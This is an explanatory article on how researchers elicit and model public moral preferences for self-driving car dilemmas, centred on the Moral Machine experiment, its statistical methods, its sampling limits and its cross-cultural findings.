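# Learning people's moral preferences and using them to guide self-driving cars and other autonomous systems

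## What does it mean to give a machine people's moral preferences?

In an autonomous vehicle, software chooses the path and speed that a human driver would otherwise choose. In an emergency, that choice may determine who gets hurt. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public how the software should choose, fitted mathematical models to their answers, and proposed ways for a vehicle to act on those models. Others have applied much the same methods to allocating donor kidneys, delivering surplus food to food banks, and shaping the answers of language models. Flanigan and Si (2026) survey these uses in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*.

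The standard example is a car whose brakes fail as it nears a pedestrian crossing. If two adults are crossing in the car's lane and one child is crossing in the other, the car must either stay in its lane and kill the adults or swerve and kill the child. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) put cases like this to millions of visitors to the Moral Machine website. In one case, staying on course kills a female doctor crossing against the signal, and swerving kills a male doctor crossing with it.

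A human driver whose brakes fail just reacts, and may never realise that there was a choice to make. But people write or train a self-driving car's software in advance, so the car has some disposition to stay on course or swerve before its brakes fail, even if nobody thought about it.

### From the tram to the tunnel

Philosophers discussed this case long before engineers built self-driving cars. Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967) describes a runaway tram whose driver can only choose between two tracks. The tram will kill five workmen on one track or a single workman on the other. Foot thought it obvious that the driver should steer towards the one, but a second case with the same numbers puzzled her. Rioters hold five hostages and demand a culprit for a crime, and a judge can save the five only by framing an innocent man and having him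 executed. Most people find that appalling. Foot's explanation was that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as he can, whereas the judge would be injuring one man to help others.

In *The Trolley Problem*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) imagined that the trolley's brakes have failed and its driver has fainted, so a bystander next to a switch must choose instead. He can let five people die, or throw the switch and kill one. On Foot's account he ought to leave the switch alone, but Thomson judged that he may throw it. A surgeon who could save five dying patients by cutting up a healthy one for organs also has to choose between killing one and letting five die, yet he may not operate. Thomson's trolley problem is to explain why the bystander may act and the surgeon may not.

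The trolley problem remains unsolved. Hallvard Lillehammer notes in *The Trolley Problem*, a collection of essays, that Thomson herself eventually denied that the bystander is morally permitted to throw the switch, while other contributors maintain that he is. The article *Thomson's Trolley Problem* argues that she was wrong to change her mind, but concedes that every proposed solution is controversial.

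Research on self-driving cars uses cases like those in this debate to ask a different question. Foot and Thomson compared two situations with equal numbers of dead and asked why the killing is permissible in one but not in the other. Surveys about cars keep the situation nearly fixed, vary the victims, and ask respondents which outcome is better. The results cannot solve Thomson's problem, but they can show how much people care whether a victim is young, or whether there are two victims instead of one.

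Jason Millar, a philosopher who taught robot ethics at Carleton University in Ottawa, presented his tunnel problem in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). The reader is alone in a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road. A child runs out in front of a narrow tunnel, trips, and blocks the entrance. The car can hit the child, or it can swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill its passenger. Millar asks how the car should react and also who should decide, a question that earlier writers had no need to ask.

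Millar thought the second question, who should decide, was as important as the first, and argued that the usual answer, the designers, was wrong. For the person in the car, the tunnel problem is in effect an end-of-life decision. In medicine, patients make such decisions, and they may refuse chemotherapy or resuscitation whatever the doctor would prefer. Millar therefore called it paternalism by design when a manufacturer fixes the answer for every customer. An old driver might always choose to die in place of a child, while most others might choose not to swerve. He considered both choices reasonable. He thought the need for consent should grow with the seriousness of the decision, as it does in medicine, so cars would not have to consult their owners about everything.

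### Why ask the public?

The medical comparison fits the passenger better than it fits the child, whose life is equally at stake but whom nobody has consulted. It fits the brake-failure case even less well, because everyone in danger is on the crossing and the car's owner is at no more risk than an onlooker. If the people who bear the harm should have a say, then the public should be asked, since anyone might one day be on that crossing.

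The danger also extends beyond the rare crash in which somebody must die. Awad and colleagues point out that harm on the road is more often possible than inevitable, and that a self-driving car will have to divide the risk among passengers, pedestrians and other drivers. A car that leaves more room for a cyclist on its right may move closer to the traffic on its left. Its choices affect even people who never buy such a car.

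Another reason to ask people is that no accepted moral theory could supply the answer. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) write that the main obstacle to automating such decisions is arguably the lack of agreed ethical principles stated precisely enough for a computer. Moral philosophers have debated these principles for centuries, and Noothigattu and colleagues propose to proceed without them by combining many people's opinions on particular dilemmas. Awad and colleagues argue only that anyone who writes rules for machines must at least know what the public thinks. In their view, neither engineers nor ethicists can settle the matter alone, because citizens who reject a solution may refuse the cars altogether. One can accept this and still deny that the majority's preferences should decide, but that dispute cannot get far without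 evidence on what people prefer.

### What people say, do and would stand by

A moral preference is a person's judgement of which of two outcomes, or which of two decision rules, is morally better. It may differ from what the person wants. A passenger may want to survive and still judge that the car should hit the wall. A person may also accept an outcome but not a rule that would produce it. Someone who agrees that the car should kill one person to spare a larger group in a particular crash may hesitate to accept a rule that spares the larger group in every crash, after seeing whom it would kill over a year.

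Researchers can look for a moral preference in what people say, in what they do, or in what they would endorse after reflection. Almost all the data on cars consist of what people say. The Moral Machine collected two kinds of answers from its visitors: their choices in particular crashes and, in an optional survey, slider settings for how much they thought each consideration mattered to them.

Behaviour is much harder to observe, since nobody can stage a fatal crash, and Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, used mice instead. They brought 192 students one at a time into a laboratory with five mice in one cage and a single mouse in another. The experimenter told each student that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. No mouse actually received a shock.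 Another 83 students only read a description of the set-up and said whether they would press the button. They were twice as likely to choose not to press it as the students in the laboratory. The laboratory group had also judged ten trolley-style dilemmas a week or two earlier, but their judgements did not predict who pressed the button.

Critics questioned the result, but Bostyn and Roets (2019) replied in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a fairly weak link, an odds ratio of 1.74. Other work also finds a gap between hypothetical and real choices. In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall and colleagues studied people who could keep money by allowing harm to another person. In a survey beforehand, 74% of respondents expected subjects to keep less money when the harm was real. Bostyn and colleagues report that subjects were instead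 more willing to harm for profit when the harm was real than when they imagined it. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, calls the evidence that trolley answers predict moral behaviour "rather mixed".

A survey answer is poor evidence of what that person would do while driving. It is less clear how far this counts against using surveys to guide self-driving cars, because a driver's swerve is partly reflex, and a programmer with months to think has little reason to copy a reflex.

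The programmer presumably wants to know what people would stand by after thinking it over. In economics, *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) draws a related distinction between revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain a person's actual choices, and normative preferences, which represent the person's real interests. At four companies it discusses, 25% to 43% of employees had joined the retirement savings plan six months after hire when they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% when the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. The employees' real interests are unlikely to have changed with the enrollment method. Beshears and colleagues list complexity and lack of personal experience among the conditions under which choices are least trustworthy, and both apply to a question about whom a car should kill. They are writing about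 a person's own interests rather than morality, but a person's first answer to an unfamiliar moral question may also be one they would take back.

### Elicit, model, aggregate, act

Turning people's moral judgements into a machine's behaviour takes four stages, and each can go wrong separately. Researchers first elicit preferences through a survey, an interview or a series of choices. They then build a model to predict people's preferences in new situations, because no set of answers will include the exact crash a car meets. Next they aggregate the preferences, because people disagree about cases such as one child against two adults, and the car can do only one thing. Finally, the car's software has to recognise the people ahead, estimate what each possible path would do to them, and apply the resulting rule in the time available.

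Noothigattu and colleagues made an early attempt at most of this chain. They used 18,254,285 choices that 1,303,778 people had made on the Moral Machine, about 14 each, to learn a model of each voter, and then merged these models into one summary of the population. When a dilemma arises, the system uses the summary to predict how the voters would rank the available outcomes, and applies a voting rule to pick one. They meant it to be used only when every technical means of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not determine the choice. The system chooses an outcome but does not address how to steer a real car towards it when sensors and consequences are uncertain.

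### Pairwise comparisons and the random-utility model

Researchers usually carry out the first stage with pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two options and picks the one they prefer. The comparison is "forced" if the person may not abstain. *Utility Engineering* (2025) applies the method to language models, describing two outcomes and requiring the model to reply with only the letter A or B. A single answer provides little information, and people do not always give the same answer twice, because wording and context affect them. Researchers therefore treat a preference as the probability that a given person, or a member of a given population, picks A over B.

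A random-utility model turns that probability into numbers attached to the options. Each option has a fixed score, which economists call its utility and write as u. Every time a person compares two options, the model adds some random noise to each score, and the person picks the option with the higher total. The noise stands for whatever the scores leave out, such as a passing mood or a slip of the finger. The person then picks A over B whenever A's lead in score is larger than the amount by which the noise happens to favour B. With one common assumption about the shape of the noise (independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side), the probability is

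P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

where exp is the exponential function. This is the Bradley-Terry model. Only the gap between the scores counts. A gap of zero gives a probability of one half, a gap of 2 gives about 0.88, and no gap, however wide, gives quite 1.

In the crossing example, someone's answers might imply a score of 1.0 for sparing an adult and 1.5 for sparing a child. If the scores add up, sparing the two adults is worth 2.0, which is 0.5 more than sparing the child. The probability that this person spares the adults is then 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 0.62. A third adult in the same lane would increase the difference to 1.5 and the probability to about 0.82.

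The 1.0 and the 1.5 are weights, which measure how much each feature of an outcome counts in a person's choice. In the simplest models, an option's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight, so adding a feature only requires adding a weight. In the example, the car has to swerve to spare the adults. If the person dislikes swerving, so that it has a weight of −0.2, the gap shrinks to 0.3 and the probability falls to about 0.57. Fitting the model means finding the weights that best reproduce the answers people gave.

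Noothigattu and colleagues, discussing a parallel study of kidney exchange, caution that a person who saves a young patient over an old one nine times in ten does not necessarily value the young patient nine times as much. In the formula above, nine times in ten corresponds to a score gap of about 2.2, which measures how consistently the person chooses one way relative to the noise. The size of a gap also depends on the noise the modeller assumes. Noothigattu and colleagues used normally distributed noise with a smaller spread, under which a gap of 0.5 gives a probability of about 0.69 instead of 0.62.

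The assumptions about people are more serious. According to *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study on kidney allocation, standard methods assume that preferences are stable and often that scores are simple weighted sums. Flanigan and Si identify two more assumptions. The first is that a person can judge each case without knowing what the machine does in the others. Someone who wants no group of pedestrians to suffer a disproportionate share of deaths cannot express that by choosing between two adults and a child, because the right choice depends on whom the car hits in other cases.

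The second is that people always have an answer. Flanigan and Si contrast two choices. One is between running over an old sandwich or a plastic bag, where nothing is at stake. The other is between one's mother and a thousand strangers, where so much is at stake on both sides that a person may be unable to decide. People forced to choose may answer both questions more or less at random, and the model will give the two options nearly equal scores in each case.

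## How did the Moral Machine measure preferences, and what did it find?

The largest collection of moral preferences about self-driving cars comes from a website called the Moral Machine. It went online on 23 June 2016, and by 20 December 2017 about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made the 39.61 million decisions that Awad and colleagues analysed. The researchers designed the site as a game that visitors would share with friends, because recruiting a representative sample in hundreds of countries would have been nearly impossible.

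### Thirteen dilemmas at a time

For each brake-failure case, visitors to the site see two pictures showing who would die if the car stayed on course and who would die if it swerved. They answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the pictures. A session has 13 dilemmas. At the end, visitors see a summary they can share online, including the character they spared most often and how their choices compare with other people's. They can play as many sessions as they like and can leave a session before finishing it.

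Each group in a dilemma has one to five members, chosen from 20 characters. These include men and women, elderly men and women, boys and girls, a baby in a stroller and a pregnant woman. There are also male and female doctors, executives, athletes and overweight people, whom the site calls "large". The other four are a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

Twelve of the 13 dilemmas test six features, with two dilemmas each for species, number, age, gender, physical fitness and social status. According to the supplement to the study by Awad and colleagues, the program builds an age dilemma by first picking a group size, say three. It then draws three pairs of characters, each matched in sex but different in age, such as a boy and a man, or a woman and an elderly woman. The younger member of each pair goes to one side and the older to the other, so the two groups match in size and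 sex. For a number dilemma, the program puts identical characters on both sides and then adds one to four more to one side. The thirteenth dilemma is entirely random and can set any group against any other.

Three more features vary at random in every dilemma. The first is which group dies if the car does nothing. The second is whether both groups are on the crossing or one is inside the car, in which case either swerving or staying on course drives the car into a concrete barrier. The third is whether there is a pedestrian signal and, if so, whether it makes a group's crossing legal or illegal. These give 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 versions of every pairing of groups. The program can form 1,421,927 pairings for the six main features, which makes 25,594,686 possible dilemmas. Most of them are number dilemmas. Age contributes only 461 pairings, but each session still contains two age dilemmas.

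### Why the features vary at random

If the children on the site had usually crossed on a green signal and the adults on a red one, nobody could tell whether visitors who spared the children cared about age or about the law. Because the site varies these details at random, over millions of age dilemmas the younger group has the green signal about as often as the older group, and the car has to swerve to save each group about equally often. A consistent tendency to spare the younger group must therefore be due to age.

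Researchers call this method conjoint analysis. Market researchers have long used it to learn which features of a product attract buyers, and political scientists use it to study how voters choose between candidates who differ in many ways. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), by Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, gave the method the form that the Moral Machine uses. The paper showed that if the features vary at random, a researcher can estimate the effect of each one by comparing simple averages, without assuming a random-utility model or any other model of how people decide.

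The Moral Machine could not vary every factor independently, because only pedestrians can jaywalk, so comparing all passengers with all pedestrians would have counted some people's disapproval of jaywalkers as a preference for passengers. Awad and colleagues therefore compared passengers with pedestrians only in dilemmas without crossing signals. To measure the effect of crossing legally, they used only dilemmas in which one group of pedestrians crossed legally and another illegally.

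The method also assumes that a person's answer doesn't depend on when a dilemma came in the session or which side of the screen each outcome was on. The site shuffled both, so Awad and colleagues could test this. The effects were much the same in the first dilemma as in the thirteenth, and whichever side an outcome was on. They also changed little when the researchers kept only each visitor's first complete session, before the visitor had seen a summary that might have influenced later answers.

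### What an effect of 0.49 means

The result for each feature is its average marginal component effect, or AMCE. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one feature of it changes, with the other features held fixed and then averaged over the combinations in which they occur. For age on the Moral Machine this comes to

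AMCE = P(spare the younger group) − P(spare the older group)

where both probabilities are averages over all the mixes of signals, swerving and passengers. The AMCE runs from −1 to 1, as Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, explain, and a value of 0 means that the feature has no systematic effect on the choice.

Awad and colleagues report an AMCE of 0.49 for age. This is the difference between the probability of sparing the younger group and the probability of sparing the older group, not the share of dilemmas in which visitors spared the young. A visitor must spare one group or the other, so the two probabilities add up to 1. If p is the probability of sparing the younger group, the AMCE is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Setting this equal to 0.49 gives p = 0.745, so visitors spared the younger group in about 74.5% of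 age dilemmas and the older group in about 25.5%.

Some researchers prefer to report the 74.5% itself, which they call a marginal mean. In the conjoint study *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 14,239 people compared proposals for regulating AI. The study uses marginal means as its main measure because they are better suited to comparing groups of respondents.

The 0.49 also depends on which groups the site chose to compare. In most conjoint experiments, two options with the same feature can face each other, but the Moral Machine's age dilemmas always set a younger group against an older one. Suppose that half of them had instead matched young with young or old with old. In those dilemmas, each age group would be spared half the time, whatever visitors thought about age. The overall probability of sparing a younger group would fall to about 0.62, the probability of sparing an older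 group would rise to about 0.38, and the AMCE would be about 0.245, even though visitors' preferences were the same. Awad and colleagues note that adding such dilemmas in equal numbers would halve five of their nine effects. All nine published effects come from direct contests, so readers can compare them with each other, but not with AMCEs from experiments that pair options differently.

"Young" is also relative. The younger group is children in some age dilemmas and ordinary adults facing elderly people in others, and the 74.5% is an average over both.

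### The nine preferences

The table lists the nine preferences from strongest to weakest worldwide. Awad and colleagues give numbers for only two of the worldwide effects, 0.49 for age and 0.06 for staying on course, and show the others as bars. They also plot the same effects across 130 countries, and the approximate spread gives an idea of each effect's size. The last column uses the formula above to convert these values into shares of choices.

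| Preference | AMCE across countries, roughly | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65% to 85% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% |
| Younger over older | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% |
| Legal crossers over jaywalkers | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63% to 73% |
| Higher status over lower | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60% to 75% |
| Fit over large | 0.05 to 0.25 | 53% to 63% |
| Women over men | 0 to 0.3 | 50% to 65% |
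| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | 50% to 60% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0 to 0.09 | 50% to 55% |

Awad and colleagues single out the first three as strong preferences that could serve as building blocks for machine ethics, or at least as topics that lawmakers must consider. The third conflicts with the 2017 guidance of a German ethics commission, which ruled out any distinction by age. Fitness, gender and a person's place inside or outside the car made much less difference to people's choices, and staying on course made almost none.

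The effects of the law and social status are harder to classify. Nicholas Evans, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, objected in Valley News that the line below the top three was arbitrary. The table partly supports him, because status has as large an effect in some countries as age has in others. However, the published figure for status compares only executives with homeless people. It leaves out the doctors, pregnant women and criminals who also appeared in the status dilemmas, although including them gives a similar result.

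The effect of 0.06 in the last row means that visitors chose to let the car stay on course about 53% of the time and to make it swerve about 47%. This is relevant to the older trolley debate because visitors seem to have seen the car much as Foot saw her tram driver, rather than as a bystander who could choose not to intervene.

Even the strongest preferences were far from unanimous. In a number dilemma, one side has the same characters as the other plus some extra ones, yet visitors spared the smaller group 20% to 30% of the time. Some may have misread the small drawings, since effects were larger among visitors who opened the written description of a dilemma. Others may have followed a simple rule, such as always letting the car continue straight ahead, which Awad and colleagues mention. A visitor who follows that rule will spare the smaller group half the time without preferring smaller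 groups.

The researchers also used the random dilemmas to rank individual characters. They compared how often visitors spared a character standing alone with how often they spared a lone adult man or woman. Visitors spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman most often. They spared the girl 15 percentage points more often than an adult and the cat 16 points less often. They spared the criminal less often than the dog but more often than the cat. These gaps are small compared with the effect of 0.49 for age, but a lone character could face a group of up to five, so visitors who preferred to save more lives would often sacrifice it whoever it was.

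The AMCEs do not resolve the example of two adults and one child, because age dilemmas always have groups of equal size, and number dilemmas start with the same characters on both sides and add extra characters to one. The results show that visitors cared about both age and number, with effects of similar size, but not how many adults outweigh a child. Answering that requires the random dilemmas or a fitted model, such as the one Noothigattu and colleagues built from the same data.

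### Who answered, and what they were shown

With so many answers, chance hardly affects the results. The standard error of the age effect is 0.0008, so repeating the study with the same kind of visitors would almost certainly give 0.49 again. Other kinds of visitors might give a different result. People found the site for themselves, and about 70% of them were men. Most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

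Awad and colleagues tested how much this mattered by reweighting their American respondents. They divided those who had completed the site's optional survey into 300 cells by age, sex, income and education, and compared each cell's share of the sample with its share of the US population in a census survey. If a cell had twice as many respondents as its population share implied, they halved its weight. Twenty cells had no respondents, but these covered less than 4% of the population. After reweighting, the effects kept their direction and order, except for the small preference between pedestrians and passengers.

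This is good evidence that, at least in the United States, the main results did not come only from the young men on the site. It cannot show that people who didn't visit the site would have agreed, because reweighting treats the older women who played the game, for example, as representative of all older women. The researchers call this a strong assumption, and they did not reweight the results for the other 129 countries.

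They also defend the sample by saying it resembles the internet-connected people who are interested in self-driving cars and likely to use them first. That would be a good defence if the study were about buyers, but the cars also endanger people who have no interest in them, and those people were less likely to take part.

The worldwide figures depend on how countries are weighted, because preferences differ between them. They give most weight to the countries with the most visitors, including the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France. One could instead count every country equally, which would give Luxembourg as much weight as India, or weight countries by population. Awad and colleagues consider all three options defensible but open to criticism. Later researchers have still used the worldwide AMCEs as a benchmark. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language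 Models*, Takemoto (2026) scores 75 configurations of language models by their distance from these figures, but warns that the data come mostly from Western participants.

The scenarios were also simplified, which a perfect sample would not have fixed. Respondents knew for certain whether each character was a child, an adult or a dog, and that each crash would kill one whole group and spare the other. A real car might estimate a 70% chance that the shape ahead is a child and a 40% chance that hitting it would be fatal. If someone would sacrifice an adult to save a child when both facts are certain, we still don't know what they would want the car to do with those estimates. Awad and colleagues accept that the certainty is unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the project manageable.

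The site also never asked visitors to imagine that one of the people on the crossing was their own child or spouse. Awad and colleagues reply that their earlier research found no strong effect of such ties on moral preferences. The omission may be an advantage when writing a general rule, since the manufacturer does not know whose child will be on the crossing.

### Why an AMCE is not a majority vote

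Several quite different populations would spare the younger group 74.5% of the time, so that figure alone doesn't show that about three quarters of people want cars to spare the young. In one such population, 74.5% of people always spare the younger group and the rest always spare the older. In another, 49% always spare the younger group and the other 51% ignore age, sparing each group half the time. In a third, everyone spares the younger group about three times in four, depending on the other details of the dilemma. Each visitor saw only two age dilemmas per session besides the random one, too few to tell these populations apart by looking at individuals.

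Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) showed in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that an AMCE can even indicate the opposite of what most people prefer, because it combines how many people hold a preference with how strongly they hold it. A strong preference here is one that overrides other considerations.

In a hypothetical example, 100 people choose between sparing a younger group and an older one. In half the dilemmas, one group has a green signal and the other a red one. The other half have no signals. Forty of the people always spare the younger group. The other 60 care most about the law, so they spare whichever group has the green signal, and they spare the older group when there are no signals. A clear majority would therefore spare the old, other things being equal. But these 60 spare the younger group in the quarter of dilemmas where it has the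 green signal. The younger group is therefore spared in 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55% of choices, and the AMCE is 0.10 in favour of the young.

The outcome also depends on how often the researchers include signals, even when the people and their opinions stay the same. If only a fifth of the dilemmas have signals, the 60 spare the younger group 10% of the time. The younger group then survives in 46% of choices overall, and the AMCE is −0.08, in favour of the old.

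Defenders of the AMCE regard this sensitivity to the strength of preferences as its main merit. *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* gives the example of a candidate's handedness. Most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate between two otherwise identical ones, but handedness would hardly ever decide a vote, so its AMCE would rightly be close to zero. In an election, the AMCE measures how much a feature changes a candidate's expected vote share, which is usually what political scientists want to know.

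The argument is sound for elections but only partly applies to cars. The closest equivalent of a vote share would be the proportion of people who agree with what the car did, averaged over its crashes. An AMCE from the Moral Machine would predict that proportion if real crashes had the same mix of groups, signals and barriers as those on the website, but nobody designed the website to match real crashes. A lawmaker deciding whether cars may take age into account at all might reasonably want to know instead how many people favour allowing it.

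The distinction probably matters little for the strong preferences. With an AMCE of 0.49, a majority could favour the old only if almost everyone else always spared the young and the majority gave age almost no weight. With an AMCE above 0.5 in these direct contests, this would be impossible. The distinction matters more for the weak preferences. An effect of 0.1 for gender could arise because 55% of people always spare women and 45% always spare men, or equally because one person in ten always spares women and the other nine do not care. Those nine could not say so, because the site had no option to treat everyone alike. Bigman and Gray's *Life and death decisions* (2020) later offered respondents that option.

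## How much do moral preferences differ between people and cultures?

If groups of people want opposite things, a rule based on the worldwide average might suit only some of them. Awad and colleagues looked for such splits among the 492,921 visitors, about a fifth of the total, who answered an optional survey about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. They divided these respondents in two on each trait in turn, and both halves always leaned the same way on all nine preferences. For example, men and women both favoured sparing female characters, though women did so more strongly.

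The strength of the preferences hardly varied either. None of the six traits changed the probability of a choice by as much as 0.1 once the researchers controlled for the other five. Gender and religiosity had the largest effects. Men were 0.06 less inclined than women to spare female characters and 0.09 more inclined to spare humans over pets. Respondents who were one standard deviation more religious were 0.09 more inclined to spare humans and 0.08 less inclined to spare people crossing legally. Awad and colleagues consider these variations important for theory but not essential for policymakers.

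Individuals can still disagree a lot. Suppose that 60% of women and 54% of men always spare female characters, and that everyone else always spares male ones. The gap between the sexes is only 0.06, but two women picked at random would disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.60 × 0.40), and a woman and a man 49% of the time. With equal numbers of each, sex would account for less than half of 1% of the variation in answers, even though everybody has a firm opinion. Someone who wants to know what a particular person prefers has to ask, because they will learn little from that person's age, sex or income.

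### Three clusters of countries

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues located visitors by their internet addresses. They then calculated the nine AMCEs, the average effects on who is spared, for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They standardised each effect by subtracting its average across countries and dividing by its standard deviation, so a score of 1 on age means that a country favours the young by one standard deviation more than the average country. The distance between two countries is then

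d = √((z₁ − z′₁)² + (z₂ − z′₂)² + … + (z₉ − z′₉)²)

where z₁ to z₉ are one country's nine scores and z′₁ to z′₉ are the other's.

The clustering program starts with each country in its own cluster. At each step it merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variation within clusters, until only one is left. The mergers form a tree, and Awad and colleagues named its three main branches Western, Eastern and Southern.

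The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the Scandinavian and English-speaking countries form separate branches within it. The Eastern cluster includes Japan and Taiwan but also Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France, and some current and former French territories.

According to the researchers, the clusters differ most clearly on age and social status. The preferences for the young and for people of higher status are weakest in the East and strongest in the South. Southern countries also favour women and fit people unusually strongly, but their preference for humans over pets is weaker than in the other two clusters. All three clusters favour pedestrians over passengers, and people crossing legally over jaywalkers, about as strongly as one another.

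These are differences of degree. The Moral Machine's website rescales each preference so that the country where it is weakest scores 0 and the country where it is strongest scores 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists the scores of four countries, out of 117 that the site ranks:

| Country | More lives over fewer | Younger over older | Higher status over lower |
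|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| China | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Japan | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Mexico | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

Despite Japan's zero, Japanese visitors still preferred to spare more people. National AMCEs for number run from roughly 0.4 to 0.6, so Japanese visitors spared the larger group in about 70% of number dilemmas, compared with about 77% for Americans.

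Standardising also enlarges small differences. The preference for staying on course varies by less than 0.1 between countries and the preference for humans over pets by about 0.4, yet both have the same influence on the tree. Some of the national figures are imprecise. The number of respondents ranged from 101 to 448,125, and a hundred visitors who judged two age dilemmas each would give an age AMCE with a margin of error of about 0.12 either way, which is more than half the difference between the two most extreme countries. A program of this kind will also produce branches even if preferences vary smoothly from country to country.

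The better evidence for the clusters is that they make sense to people who know the countries. The program had no information about geography, language or religion, but its branches broadly match a well-known map of cultural values by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. Language does not seem to explain the clusters, because the same ones appeared among visitors who looked only at the pictures, and the program placed Spain beside Portugal instead of among the Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America.

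### What goes with the national differences

Awad and colleagues measured how far each country's moral preferences were from those of the United States, and how far its culture was from American culture according to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The rank correlation between the two distances was 0.49, so countries that are culturally closer to the United States tend to have moral preferences more like its own, with many exceptions.

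People in individualistic countries, where the culture stresses the distinct value of each person, had a stronger preference for saving more lives. People in collectivistic countries, where the culture stresses respect for older people, had a weaker preference for saving the young. Awad and colleagues think this difference could be an obstacle to any universal rule, because they consider the number and age of the people saved to be the two most important issues for policymakers.

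Respondents in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare jaywalkers. The researchers suggest that people elsewhere may be more tolerant because they are used to seeing rules broken without punishment. Respondents in countries with more unequal incomes had a stronger preference for sparing executives over homeless people. Inequality may shape people's moral views, or egalitarian norms may affect both how incomes are distributed and how people answer. The preference for sparing women was stronger in countries where women's health and survival were better relative to men's, on an index that also reflects female infanticide and sex-selective abortion.

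Awad and colleagues take these correlations as a sign that they measured something real despite using a self-selected sample. They do not claim to have found causes, but they report that the results hold after controlling for several other factors.

Another problem, which ordinary controls often miss, is that neighbouring countries and countries with a common ancestry resemble each other in many ways at once, as Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) point out in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*. Much of Latin America has high inequality, but it also shares languages, a religion and a colonial history. If people across the region favour executives over the homeless, twenty Latin American countries may provide much less than twenty separate pieces of evidence that inequality is responsible.

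Claessens and colleagues simulated pairs of national characteristics that had no causal connection but clustered by geography or ancestry. A standard test should wrongly find a relationship 5% of the time, but it did so up to 77% of the time when the characteristics clustered strongly by geography and 36% when they clustered strongly by ancestry. The researchers also reanalysed twelve published correlations, and half became compatible with no association. Individualism and income inequality, two of the predictors in the Moral Machine study, were among the characteristics that followed shared ancestry. The study's correlations with these two are therefore weaker evidence than a sample of 130 countries suggests. Even a sound correlation between countries would not show that more individualistic people within a country want cars to save more lives.

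### Trolley dilemmas in 42 countries

In June 2017 the Moral Machine site added a section with three traditional dilemmas. Switch is Thomson's case of the bystander who can divert the trolley from five people to one. In Loop, the one person's track leads back towards the five, who survive only because that person's body stops the trolley. In Footbridge, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a large person off a bridge to stop the trolley. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people who completed all three.

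In all 42 countries, respondents accepted the sacrifice most often in Switch and least often in Footbridge. The national averages were 81% for Switch, 72% for Loop and 51% for Footbridge. The gap between Switch and Loop was similar across the countries with large samples, but the gap between Loop and Footbridge varied. Awad and colleagues infer that basic features of human thinking produce the ordering, while culture affects how strongly people object to pushing someone. The consistent ordering fits that explanation, but it could also come from norms that all 42 countries happen to share.

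Americans accepted sacrifice much more often than Chinese or Japanese respondents, as in earlier research. But Asian countries differed widely from one another. China and Japan were among the least accepting Eastern countries, and the United States was among the most accepting Western ones. Many studies had compared only these countries, so they probably exaggerated the difference between East and West.

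The best predictor that the researchers examined in detail was relational mobility, or how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Across the 23 countries with data, its correlation with accepting the sacrifice was 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge. The link remained after controlling for individualism, national income and religiosity.

Their explanation concerns reputation. Experiments show that people see those who endorse sacrificing one person to save five as less trustworthy and are less willing to choose them as partners. Where friends are hard to replace, losing them over such an opinion does more harm, so people may keep it to themselves or never come to hold it. The data count against the opposite but also plausible prediction that people who must constantly compete for new friends would be more careful.

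The explanation remains a conjecture. The experiments on trustworthiness took place in Western societies with high relational mobility, so nobody had shown that the opinion damages a reputation in the societies where it is supposed to matter most. Asian countries also account for most of the correlation. In Switch, the correlation among Asian countries alone is 0.95, but the published significance levels imply that it is based on only six countries.

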